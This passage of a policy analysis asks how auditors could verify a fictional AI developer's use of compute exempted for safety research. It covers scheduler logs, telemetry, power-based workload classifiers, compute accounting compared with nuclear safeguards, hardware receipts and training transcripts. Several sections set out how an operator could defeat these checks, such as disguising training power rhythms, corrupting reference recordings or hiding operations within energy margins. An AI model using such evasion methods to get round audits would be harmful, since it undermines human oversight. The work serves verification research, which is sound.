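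If the fictional developer had 3,000 chips doing inference of this kind, monitoring them would take another 600 chips, which is 6% of its fleet but 30% of its 2,000 exempted chips. Under a purpose test, the developer could probably run the monitoring on exempted chips, though it might have to show that preventing data theft protects society and not just the company. Under a use test, the answer depends on how the developer uses the alerts. The monitoring helps to shape the weights if the developer removes flagged attempts from the training data or penalises the model for them, but not if the alerts only lead staff to pause a run.

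Displacement is a greater concern here than with a one-off evaluation, because monitoring uses chips throughout training. If the developer would have monitored its models anyway, moving the work to exempted chips frees 600 unrestricted chips for commercial training. The exemption would then support capability research even if nobody misused the exempted chips. A rule could prevent this by exempting only safety work beyond what the developer already does or has to do, but someone would have to establish that baseline.

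The label "safety research" is also a poor guide to how work affects capabilities. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues calculated a general capability score for each of dozens of language models and compared it with the model's scores on safety benchmarks (standard tests used to measure safety). Scores on many of these benchmarks rose closely with general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety. Scores on other safety benchmarks had little or no correlation with capability.

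The models in that study are now old, and a correlation doesn't show that any particular safety project made a model more capable. A more capable model may also be safer in some respects. But the study makes higher safety scores weaker evidence in a purpose test, because a developer that cites them to show what its exempted chips were for may only have trained a more capable model. Even research sincerely meant to improve safety can become part of commercial products, as learning from human feedback did.

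### Amount and effect

One can measure a piece of work's contribution to a model by how much of the resource it used or by how much difference it made. Resource use is much easier to check, but it is a poor guide to importance because small experiments can produce valuable ideas.

The best evidence for this is Barnett's 2025 finding that around half of the innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 stayed under a limit of eight H100s. According to Scher, that limit corresponds to about 10^21 FLOP in total. This is about 0.01% of the 9 × 10^24 FLOP in the fictional developer's commercial training run. Eight of the developer's chips would take four to ten days to do that much computation at the utilisation rates that Denain and Wu assume.

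An amount this small would fall within the margin of error. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%, which here is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or the compute of 2,700 such experiments. The Frontier Model Forum's 5% allowance for approximations equals the compute of 450.

Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail at larger scale, so researchers need much more compute to find out which ones to trust. He also cites Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefits of several of the most important innovations differ between small and large scale. Barnett's finding therefore doesn't mean that a company could develop a leading model's methods on a few hidden chips. An idea may come from an experiment on eight chips, but confirming it may take hundreds or thousands, which are easier to trace.

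Measuring the effect instead would credit a small experiment properly, but it requires knowing what would have happened without the experiment. If a rival published the same idea two months later, the experiment gave the developer a two-month lead, but if the product team was about to discover the idea anyway, the experiment had almost no effect.

The effects of individual contributions also don't always sum to their combined effect. Suppose a commercial model would take 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train with old methods. A safety team on exempted chips finds a technique that halves this, and a product team finds another that halves it again, so the model takes only 10^25 FLOP. Without the safety team's technique, it would have taken 2 × 10^25, so that technique saved 10^25 FLOP. The same is true of the product team's technique. But together they saved 3 × 10^25, and a third of this saving can't be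 attributed to either technique alone. Crediting the techniques in the order the company adopted them would instead give the safety team two thirds of the saving if its technique came first and one third if it came second.

Direct use has a milder version of this problem. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* warns that the sum of pre-training and post-training compute may become a worse and worse guide to capability, because post-training can achieve more with each FLOP. A day of post-training on an exempted chip may therefore have added more to capability than a day of pre-training, although a table of chip-hours would count them equally.

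The better measure depends on the aim of the rule. If a regulator wants to know whether a developer kept its exempted chips on permitted work, chip-hours are enough. If it wants to limit how fast models improve, chip-hours will miss some of the most important contributions, and the effects of contributions will be too uncertain to support a precise limit. The regulator could instead require the developer to list every finding from exempted work that its product teams adopted, regardless of how much compute the experiment used. The list would include the safety team's web-page filter only if someone on the product team remembered where the idea came from.

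## How far do compute logs and totals go?

Compute leaves better records than ideas do. Operators of large clusters have to share them among users, charge for their use and repair failed parts, which generates records even if nobody meant them as evidence. These records usually don't include the purpose of a job, which is usually what an exemption depends on.

### What the records contain

Most large clusters have a job scheduler, a program that queues jobs and starts each one when enough chips are free. It typically records each job's user, project label, number of chips, and start and end times. Suppose the fictional developer's scheduler shows that an engineer trained a reward model (a model that scores another model's answers) on 512 chips for 36 hours, under the label "safety". The job used 18,432 chip-hours, or about 0.4% of the exempted chips' time in the quarter.

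The chip count and duration are probably right, because the scheduler started and stopped the job itself. The label is only what the engineer typed. A scheduler can reject a label if the user doesn't belong to the project or the project has used up its budget, but it can't check whether the reward model will make a product more honest or just more popular. An engineer whose own project has run out of chips has a reason to use another project's label, and an honest engineer may reuse last month's script without updating the label. The log ends when the job does, so it doesn't show whether the product team later used the reward model.

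A developer that rents its chips also receives bills from another company, which has a good reason to count every hour. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, interviewed cloud providers and read their privacy policies to find out what they record. Billing records cover the hardware a customer requested and how long they used it, and would be very difficult or impossible for the customer to alter. If the bills show 21.6 million chip-hours and the scheduler log shows only 20 million, either some chips sat idle or some jobs are missing from the log. A developer with its own data centres has no outside record of this kind.

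Providers also collect telemetry, a stream of automatic measurements, to keep the hardware working properly. All of them measure things like power use and traffic between machines, and some measure how busy each chip's processing cores and memory are. But according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), current GPUs (the most common type of AI chip) offer little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and a resourceful operator can modify the chips.

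| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler log | User, project label, chips, start and end times | Whether the label is true, and what happened to the results |
| Cloud bill | Customer, type of hardware, hours | Which jobs ran, and whether the chips were busy |
| Cluster telemetry | Power use, traffic between machines | The purpose, code and data |
| Chip telemetry | Activity of cores and memory | The purpose, code and data |

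Cloud providers could answer more of these questions by inspecting the code and data, but they normally can't. Heim and colleagues think that shouldn't change, and their proposals rely on records that providers mostly have already.

### Telling training from inference

Training and inference (running a finished model) use chips differently, and a provider can see some of the difference from outside. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run in 2024 to occupy tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, keep them about equally busy throughout, and exchange little data with the internet. The machines would also communicate in regular patterns, because they must combine their results. A provider could ask customers to declare what they were running, compare the declarations with its measurements, and investigate mismatches.

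Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy, using measurements from a research cluster. They warn that researchers mostly ran these workloads themselves, on less varied hardware and software than a commercial provider would have. Even a 5% error rate may be too high, because the provider would misclassify 1,000 jobs if the fictional developer ran 20,000 in a quarter.

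More recent classifiers do better, at least when nobody disguises the workload. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained one on more than 1,400 records of chip telemetry, many of them from training they had disguised as other work. It was 98.2% accurate overall, but identified only 43% to 87% of the hardest disguised workloads, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) report in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*.

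Measuring electricity outside the chip removes the need to trust the chip's own telemetry. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a sensor around the power cable of an H200, a newer relative of the H100. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen before. Training was particularly easy to recognise from the moment when it updates the weights. A version hardened against disguises detected at least 99% of hidden training for three of four disguise methods it hadn't seen.

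These methods all need access to individual chips or their cables. Kimpson and colleagues instead looked for signs of training in the power use of a whole data centre. During training, chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, so their combined power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator could hide the rhythm in up to 73% of five-minute observations by varying the amount of work greatly from one step to the next. Observing for a full day still detected at least 87% of these disguised runs. In small tests, the disguise also increased the compute needed to achieve the same training result by 93% to 267%. However, the power data was simulated, and other loads with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms.

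An inspector can record the permitted work and investigate anything that looks different, rather than teach a classifier what forbidden work looks like. Kimpson (2026) tried this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using one H200 running a small model. The monitor detected all 188 periods of training hidden among declared inference, usually within seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

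One event is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but if the same rate held on each of the fictional developer's 2,000 exempted chips, an inspector would get about 490,000 false alarms in a quarter. The inspector would have to look for alarms that occur on many chips at once, and would then probably miss small experiments. The operator can also sabotage the reference recording. Kimpson found that adding 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of covert training, with no sign that anything was wrong.

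For the exempted chips, compute logs and totals help most if the permitted work looks physically different from the forbidden work. If the developer says that it uses the chips only to test finished models, any training on them is suspicious. But the safety team also trained models for its study of flattery, and training a small model for that purpose looks much like training one to improve a product. Scale would reveal some abuses, since a run that occupies all 2,000 chips for a month is unlikely to be one of a few dozen small experiments.

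Another approach is to make large training runs impractical, so that nobody needs to recognise them. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes dividing a data centre into small groups of chips and limiting the traffic between them to what inference needs. The company estimates that training a model ten times the size of today's largest would then take at least 350 times as many chip-hours. That figure comes from an AI-generated analysis of a design that nobody has built or tested. The company also says the design offers weaker guarantees for smaller models. The restrictions would obstruct much legitimate safety research, because researchers couldn't do ordinary training or fine-tuning on the restricted chips.

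### Adding up a quarter's compute

Compute accounting is a way to check whether a developer's declared work is enough to explain what its chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. An auditor calculates the chips' capacity, multiplies it by their utilisation to get the compute they delivered, and subtracts the declared uses to find how much compute is unexplained.

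The fictional developer's 10,000 chips have a capacity of 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the quarter. Suppose it declares the following uses:

| Declared use | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Training the commercial model | 9 × 10^24 |
| Experiments and discarded versions | 7 × 10^24 |
| Synthetic data and other inference | 6 × 10^24 |
| Safety research on the exempted chips | 6 × 10^24 |
| Total | 2.8 × 10^25 |

Utilisation is the hardest figure to establish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work, the hardware and the software quality. Lucid Computing cites 38% to 43% for Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model. A whole cluster would usually have lower utilisation than a single well-tuned run, because of its idle hours and small experiments. But suppose this developer keeps its chips busy, and the auditor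 is confident that average utilisation over the quarter was between 35% and 45%.

At 35% utilisation, the chips delivered 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly less than the developer declared, so the remainder is below zero. At 40%, they delivered 3.1 × 10^25, which leaves 3.1 × 10^24 unexplained. At 45%, they delivered 3.5 × 10^25, which leaves 7.0 × 10^24. The exempted chips would deliver 6.2 × 10^24 in the whole quarter at 40%, or 7.0 × 10^24 at 45%. The accounts are therefore consistent both with no undeclared work and with as much undeclared work as the exempted chips could do in the quarter.

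A negative remainder doesn't clear the developer either. It may mean that the auditor underestimated utilisation, or that the developer declared work it never did, perhaps to cover up something else. The auditor would have to check the declared uses separately, for instance by repeating part of the work.

Each percentage point of utilisation equals 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP. If better measurements narrowed the utilisation range to 39–41%, the remainder would be between 2.3 × 10^24 and 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The auditor would then know that the declaration was incomplete and that the missing work was at most about 60% of what the exempted chips could do.

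Metering the exempted chips separately would help even if utilisation remained just as uncertain:

| Chips | Delivered at 35% | Delivered at 45% | Declared | Unexplained remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | Below zero to 7.0 × 10^24 |
| 8,000 unrestricted | 2.2 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Below zero to 6.0 × 10^24 |
| 2,000 exempted | 5.4 × 10^24 | 7.0 × 10^24 | 6.0 × 10^24 | Below zero to 1.0 × 10^24 |

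Most of the uncertainty came from the unrestricted chips, which the developer may use as it likes. Excluding them reduces the largest possible remainder from 7.0 × 10^24 to 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP. That is still enough for a thousand experiments of 10^21 FLOP each, and experiments of that size can produce an important training method.

Compute accounting can reveal undeclared work, but even perfect metering would not show whether declared work was labelled correctly. If the developer used half of its exempted chips to train a commercial model and declared the work as safety research, the declared total would still match the delivered total exactly.

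### Model FLOP and hardware FLOP

An honest developer can also have a large remainder if it and the auditor count different things. Developers often calculate training compute as model FLOP, which is based on the size of the model and the amount of data and counts each necessary operation once. Hardware FLOP includes every operation the chips carry out, including any repeats.

Hardware FLOP and model FLOP differ mainly because of recomputation, which saves memory by repeating the prediction part of training, about a third of the work. Repeating all of that part once raises a run's total from 10^25 FLOP to 1.33 × 10^25. If the chips repeat it one and a half times on average, the total is 1.5 × 10^25. An auditor who compared that hardware total with a declared 10^25 would find 5 × 10^24 FLOP undeclared, though the developer had hidden nothing.

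In the fictional developer's commercial run, recomputation can add 3 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the whole remainder at 40% utilisation. It can explain that much of the remainder if the 40% is the share of peak speed used for all operations, including repeats. If the 40% counts only model FLOP, the auditor has already excluded recomputation, and the remainder needs another explanation.

A developer could also claim to have repeated operations that it never repeated, and use the time for something else. To limit this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting a maximum ratio of hardware FLOP to model FLOP. Forbidding recomputation altogether would make the accounting simpler but training much less efficient. Inference doesn't usually involve recomputation, so the problem hardly arises there.

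### Estimating compute with power meters

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to do compute accounting with sensors outside the chips, so that an auditor doesn't have to trust the operator's software. The simplest uses electricity meters to count the hours in which chips were active. The auditor calculates how many chip-hours the declared work would have needed, assuming it ran very efficiently.

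At 45% utilisation, the fictional developer's 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP would need 17.3 million chip-hours. If all its chips were active throughout the quarter, they ran for 21.6 million chip-hours, which leaves 4.3 million unexplained, about the same as the exempted chips' total. An assumption of high utilisation stops the developer from gaining hidden compute by improving its software. But it is unfair to an honest developer whose chips ran at 36%, because a fifth of their time would look suspicious. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what developers achieve in practice, and giving technical help to those with lower utilisation.

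The auditor could instead estimate the number of operations from the energy the chips used. This requires knowing how much energy an operation takes, which depends on the format of the numbers, the clock speed, the temperature and even the values the chip multiplies. The auditor could also combine metering with workload classification, and accept only chip-hours in which the power pattern matched work the auditor had checked. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might fit a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping the same pattern. All three methods need sensors that the operator can't tamper with, and inspections for hidden power cables and unmetered generators.

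In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much work an operator could hide from a perfect power meter. On an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, they found that an operation in a common 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mainly on the values involved. The auditor has to allow for the higher figure. If the operator arranges for the declared work to use only 1.10 picojoules per operation, it has 1.09 left over from each one. That is enough for two hidden operations in a simpler 8-bit format, which can use as little as 0.51 picojoules each. The operator can free up more energy by keeping the chip's idle power use low.

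Hidden work also needs time on the chip, so the operator can hide less if declared work keeps the chip busy. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of capacity, and the operator could hide operations equal to 116% of the chip's 16-bit capacity. This figure can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast. If the hidden work also has to use the 16-bit format, the limit is 66%.

These are upper limits, and they assume several conditions that an operator might not be able to meet at once. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. On the fictional developer's cluster, the same proportion would be 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is more than the total it declared.

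The limit fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, which included letting the auditor rerun the declared work at a known operating point of the chip. But 5.9% of the fictional cluster's capacity is still 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or about three quarters of what the exempted chips would deliver at 40% utilisation. The measurements come from A100s, so the figures for the developer's newer chips could be quite different. Still, they suggest that power meters are much better at recognising a large training run than at counting operations. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses chips that securely count and report their own operations, which could give a more exact total.

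### The comparison with nuclear material

To account for a plant's nuclear material over a given period, inspectors take the amount at the start, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the amount there at the end. The difference is called "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because weighing and sampling are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes, so inspectors compare it with the expected measurement error before drawing conclusions.

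Suppose a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, and the standard deviation of the measurement error is 1%, or 80 kg. If inspectors accept a 5% chance of a false alarm, they raise the alarm when more than about 130 kg appears to be missing. A theft would have to be about 260 kg for them to have a 95% chance of detecting it this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

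The same test works for compute. If the auditor treats the range from 35% to 45% as two standard deviations either side of 40%, one standard deviation is 2.5 percentage points, or 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. With a 5% chance of a false alarm, the threshold is 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so the remainder of 3.1 × 10^24 at 40% is just too small to trigger an investigation. The undeclared work would have a 95% chance of triggering one if it reached 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is slightly more than the exempted chips would deliver in the quarter at 40%.

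Compute is better suited to this kind of accounting than other AI resources. Baker and colleagues point out that AI chips are specialised and take up a lot of space, whereas data and algorithms are easy to hide. They also recommend copying some of the nuclear agency's practices, such as having inspectors read meters on site while the owner watches, so that sensitive data stays in the building.

Plutonium still exists after it is used or moved, so inspectors can often weigh it again if a measurement looks wrong, and any missing material must be somewhere. Used FLOP leave no stock that auditors can measure again. A missing 3 × 10^24 FLOP may have trained a secret model, or may never have been performed because the chips ran more slowly than the auditor assumed.

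An AI developer also has more control over the error than a nuclear plant operator does. A plant operator can falsify samples but can't change how much a kilogram of plutonium weighs, whereas a developer can change how much energy an operation takes and how efficiently its chips run. The auditor therefore can't assume that errors are random, as the statistical test requires. A developer that understands the test can keep its hidden work just below the threshold.

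Compute also has no threshold like the 8 kg of plutonium that is roughly enough for a bomb. Nuclear inspectors can use that figure to judge whether their measurements are good enough, but the amount of exempted compute that matters to a commercial model depends on what the developer does with it. A month of training on all the exempted chips might produce nothing useful, while an experiment of 10^21 FLOP, about a two-thousandth of the standard deviation in this example, might produce the method that the commercial model relies on.

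## What can signed records and repeated training prove?

Compute totals show how much work a developer's chips did, but not which data they processed or which model they produced. To find that out, an auditor needs records that identify each run's inputs and outputs and that the developer can't rewrite later. The hardware can sign such records during the run, or the auditor can repeat part of the run afterwards and compare results. Both methods can provide good evidence about a run the developer has declared. They provide much weaker evidence that no other run took place, and they can't establish what a run was for.

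### From a hash to a chain of receipts

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. A developer can therefore give an auditor the hash of a secret dataset today, and if the auditor asks to see the dataset next year, the developer can't substitute another because its hash wouldn't match.

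For a large dataset, the developer can hash each document, then hash the results in pairs until one hash is left. This structure is called a Merkle tree. To prove later that a document was in a set of a billion, the developer has to reveal only that document and about 30 hashes.

A hash shows that a file existed when the auditor received the hash, but showing that a chip trained on the file requires a signature from the hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. When the environment starts, the hardware signs a measurement of the software loaded into it, and anyone can check the signature with the manufacturer's help.

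That measurement covers only the software. To produce a receipt for a training run, the software must also hash the starting weights, the training data and the final weights, and include the hashes in a signed statement. An auditor who has read the software then knows that it produced the final weights from those starting weights and that data.

Receipts form a chain if the weights that one run produced are the starting weights of the next. For the fictional developer's commercial model, the chain might look like this, with W1 to W4 standing for the hashes of the weights:

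| Step | Starting weights | Data | Weights produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Random | Web pages and books | W1 |
| Fine-tuning | W1 | Chosen examples | W2 |
| Reinforcement learning | W2 | Tasks and rewards | W3 |
| Compression for cheaper use | W3 | None | W4 |
| Serving customers | W4 | Customers' questions | None |

The chain needs a receipt for the compression step, which is easy to forget. Without one, the weights that customers use won't match any weights that came out of training, even if the developer has done nothing wrong. The chain must also begin with weights that the auditor knows to be random. Otherwise, the developer could train a model in an undeclared run and present the result as a starting point.

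### Which parts exist today

Hashing and signing files is routine, and cloud providers sell trusted execution environments as "confidential computing". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a 2026 survey, mentions products from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Customers mainly use these products to run software on rented machines without letting the machines' owner read their data.

Support for training is more limited. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support work that spans several chips. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, have since tested it on eight Nvidia B200 chips in one machine. Inference slowed by about 1% to 3% when they configured the software well. Training slowed by 10% to 13% because the chips had to encrypt everything they sent each other.

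Asad and Grunseid did not measure training across several machines or test whether the protection would withstand an attack. The fictional safety team could therefore probably get receipts for experiments that fit on one eight-chip machine. A commercial run on the 8,000 unrestricted chips would need 1,000 such machines, and its overhead could be much higher. Even at 13% overhead, receipts for all 2,000 exempted chips would use as much computing as 260 of them provide.

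Security is also harder in tracing than in ordinary confidential computing, which protects a customer from the owner of the machine. In tracing, the owner may be trying to deceive an auditor, and it can keep the chips in its own building for years. O'Gara and colleagues consider strong protection against physical tampering essential, possibly even against attackers with a state's resources, and list it as an open research problem.

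*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that could see all data and instructions going in and out. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret key that the chip uses to sign statements. The second processors could also combine their records, so that thousands of chips jointly attest that a model took less than a stated amount of compute, without revealing the exact figure. This is still a research proposal, and its designers expect early versions to compromise on security.

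Network taps would avoid the need to trust the AI chips. A tap is a device that records the traffic passing through a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a gateway that hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The operator must later show that its declared workloads account for this traffic. Baker and colleagues also discuss taps that engineers could add to existing machines, on the links between chips inside the data centre. However, the gateway is only a schematic design, and engineers may still have to develop suitable taps for the links between chips.

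A gateway around the exempted chips would work well for detecting a model being copied out. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights is a 200-gigabyte file, and the developer would have to explain where it went. But the safety team's finding about flattery would fit in a short email. The gateway would record that email too, but the auditor would have little reason to pick it out from the other messages.

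### Training transcripts

Repeating part of a run can provide evidence even if the chips can't sign receipts. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) made an influential early proposal. Each AI chip's built-in software would pause at random moments and hash the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would later visit a random sample of chips and collect the hashes.

For each hash, the developer would have to present a training transcript that explains it. A transcript consists of the training data in order, the settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during the run. Inspectors would load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next, and see whether they got nearly the same weights. They would do this on a small cluster that both sides trusted, to keep the developer's data and weights secret.

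Suppose the inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a month-long run with at least twice the compute of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. If each chip saves a hash every ten days on average, Shavit's formula for the number of chips to visit gives about 200 a month out of the fictional developer's 10,000. But an experiment on eight chips would probably go undetected. A random sample of 200 would include at least one of those eight only about 15% of the time, and that chip might not have saved a hash during the experiment.

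The plan also left open how to tell a true transcript from a false one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed several tests for this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). One relies on a language model being temporarily better at predicting text it has just trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the text the developer claims to have used just before it, the claim is probably false. Another test requires the developer to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. If the developer later changes even one document in the declared dataset, the order will no longer match the checkpoints.

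Choi and colleagues tried their tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million weights, which they trained on 8.8 billion tokens, and on published models with up to a billion weights. The tests detected checkpoints that had not come from real training. They could also detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a segment (the stretch of training between two checkpoints). These tests used 1% of the data and added 1.3% to the compute of the original run, not counting any training that the auditor repeated.

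Undeclared data was harder to find, because the auditor can't test a model on text that nobody has disclosed. When Choi and colleagues added 5% computer code to one segment, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the segment confirmed the problem. But they concede that a modest addition to a few segments would go unnoticed, so the method can't yet detect copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the developer doesn't know the training data in advance. This limitation matters more now than in 2023, because developers use reinforcement learning heavily in post-training.

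Researchers have forged proofs of training that passed earlier checks. Choi and colleagues say their tests catch all the forgeries published by the time of their paper, but they don't claim that the tests are provably secure.

Later work has made repeated training more practical. The same training rarely produces exactly the same weights on two kinds of chip, so an auditor with different hardware may suspect an honest developer. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients (the adjustments that training makes to the weights) and allows for the differences that hardware causes. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents a system that lets the developer fine-tune a model at full speed on ordinary AI chips and record hashes along the way. A trusted execution environment on a conventional processor then recomputes a sample of the work, so the customer can check it without seeing the weights.

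*SciCheck* (2026) reduces the storage needed for checkpoints, each of which can take up terabytes for a large model. After every epoch (one pass through the training data), the developer publishes a single hash covering all the checkpoints from that epoch. After the hash is published, a public source of randomness determines which segments the auditor will repeat. The developer keeps those segments and deletes the rest. Developers of large language models often train on most of their data only once, so they would have to repeat this process more than once per epoch to save much space.

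### How many segments to repeat

If a share *f* of the segments is false and the auditor repeats *n* segments chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. For example, if 5% of the segments are false and the auditor repeats 60, the chance of missing every false segment is 0.95^60, or about 4.6%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one.

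The total number of segments doesn't appear in the formula, so dividing a run into shorter segments reduces the compute needed for the check. The last column below assumes that the fictional developer's commercial run has 10,000 segments.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 60 checks hit one | Checks needed for a 95% chance | Compute for those checks, as a share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
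| 5% | 95% | 59 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 45% | 299 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 2,995 | 30% |

The whole run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP, so 60 segments take 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A trusted cluster of 100 chips at 40% utilisation would need about 16 days for that.

The formula assumes that the auditor picks segments independently and at random. If the auditor picks a large part of the run without repeating any segment, the true chance is somewhat higher. The formula also assumes that the developer committed to the whole transcript before learning which segments the auditor would pick. If the developer could replace the chosen segments afterwards, the check would be worthless.

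Another assumption is that the auditor always recognises a false segment after repeating it. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of catching the developer in the 5% case falls from 95% to 78%. The auditor must also never mistake normal hardware differences for a false segment, or honest developers will fail the audit.

These assumptions are reasonable if a developer faked a large part of a run, but less so if it hid a small restricted dataset. Suppose a research-only collection contains 1.5 billion tokens, which is 0.01% of the commercial model's 15 trillion. If the developer used it all in one of the 10,000 segments, 60 checks would have a 0.6% chance of including that segment. If the developer spread it evenly over the run, every segment would be false, but only one token in 10,000 would be undeclared. The difference in the weights would probably be too small to distinguish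 from hardware noise.

### Cryptographic proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof can show that someone did a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. The developer first commits to its data and weights with a method similar to hashing. It then expresses the training as a huge set of equations and produces a short proof that it knows values satisfying all of them. Anyone can check the proof quickly. The proof covers every step instead of a sample and, unlike a hardware receipt, doesn't require trust in a chip manufacturer.

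The main drawback is the time and memory needed to produce the proof. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, review a system for models with 3 to 13 billion weights. It proves a kind of fine-tuning that needs little compute, in which a small add-on is trained and the original weights stay unchanged. Proving a single step took between two and four minutes on an A100 chip, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. AI chips are fast at rough arithmetic with short numbers, but proofs need exact arithmetic, often with very long numbers. A proof must also account for every intermediate result. For one step of a model with 7 billion weights, this took 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and the work fitted on one chip only because the system handled the model layer by layer.

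Another system, described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), took 17 to 31 seconds to prove each step. At that rate, proving a fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps would take two to four days. Checking the combined proof for that many steps took about an eighth of a second on a laptop. These times are practical for an important fine-tuning run, such as one on a dataset with a disputed licence.

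The fictional developer could pre-train its commercial model in 26 days on all 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation. If proving took a thousand times as long, it would occupy the same chips for 71 years. The thousandfold ratio comes from fine-tuning and may not hold for pre-training, but proofs would have to take far less computing time before anyone could use them on a large model.

Proving something about the finished model takes much less computation. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test questions, then proves how well the model did on them without revealing the weights. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main parts of this computation took 131 seconds. That time doesn't depend on how long the training lasted, because the proof leaves out the training. Such a proof could show that a model meets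 a safety standard, but not which data or chips produced it.

### What the records can and can't support

An auditor may want to show that a run used certain inputs, that no other run contributed to the model, or that the run served a permitted purpose. Receipts are best suited to the first of these. If the hardware is secure and the auditor has checked the software, a receipt identifies everything the software read. Repeated training gives less exact evidence for the same claim. Neither method shows where a dataset came from or what its licence allows.

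*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests that trusted execution environments might also attest that a run did not use a prohibited dataset. Comparing hashes isn't enough, because a copy with different line breaks has a different hash. Inside the trusted environment, the auditor would need to run a program that searches the training data for passages from the prohibited dataset.

Showing that no other run contributed is much harder. Suppose the fictional developer presents a complete chain of receipts for its commercial model, and every run in it used only unrestricted chips. If the receipts are sound, no exempted chip computed any of the model's weights, which rules out one form of direct use. But the receipts don't show whether exempted chips generated the file of synthetic examples in the training data or ran the experiments that determined the software's hundreds of settings.

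To rule that out, the auditor needs receipts from all 2,000 exempted chips, covering every hour in which they could have done the work. O'Gara and colleagues list counters that can only go up as a possible component of such a system. If a counter numbers each receipt, a missing receipt leaves a gap in the numbers. Even ten chips without receipts for the quarter could have delivered 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, enough for 31 experiments of 10^21 FLOP.

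Showing that no undeclared run contributed to a model would require receipts from every chip the developer could have used, including rented and hidden chips. Shavit proposed an international directory of chip owners, but noted that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, many without the necessary security features. Some chips would also have to be exempt from monitoring, for instance because they do other scientific work, and the guarantee would not cover them. Shavit pointed out that a company could publish transcripts of its large training runs without proving that it had trained no other models. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, which would rely partly on intelligence agencies, interviews and whistleblowers.

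Even receipts from every chip would record only what computers did. They could show that the flattery study ran and which files it produced, but not whether an engineer remembered its conclusion when designing the commercial model's web-page filter.

No receipt can establish a run's purpose. Suppose the safety team trains a reward model to study flattery, and the product team trains one to make its chatbot more popular. If both use the same code, data and starting weights, their receipts will contain identical hashes for all three. The hashes of the finished weights will probably differ, but only because of hardware noise, which is unrelated to purpose. Shavit similarly notes that the hardware is the same whether a model is meant to benefit society or to help criminals.

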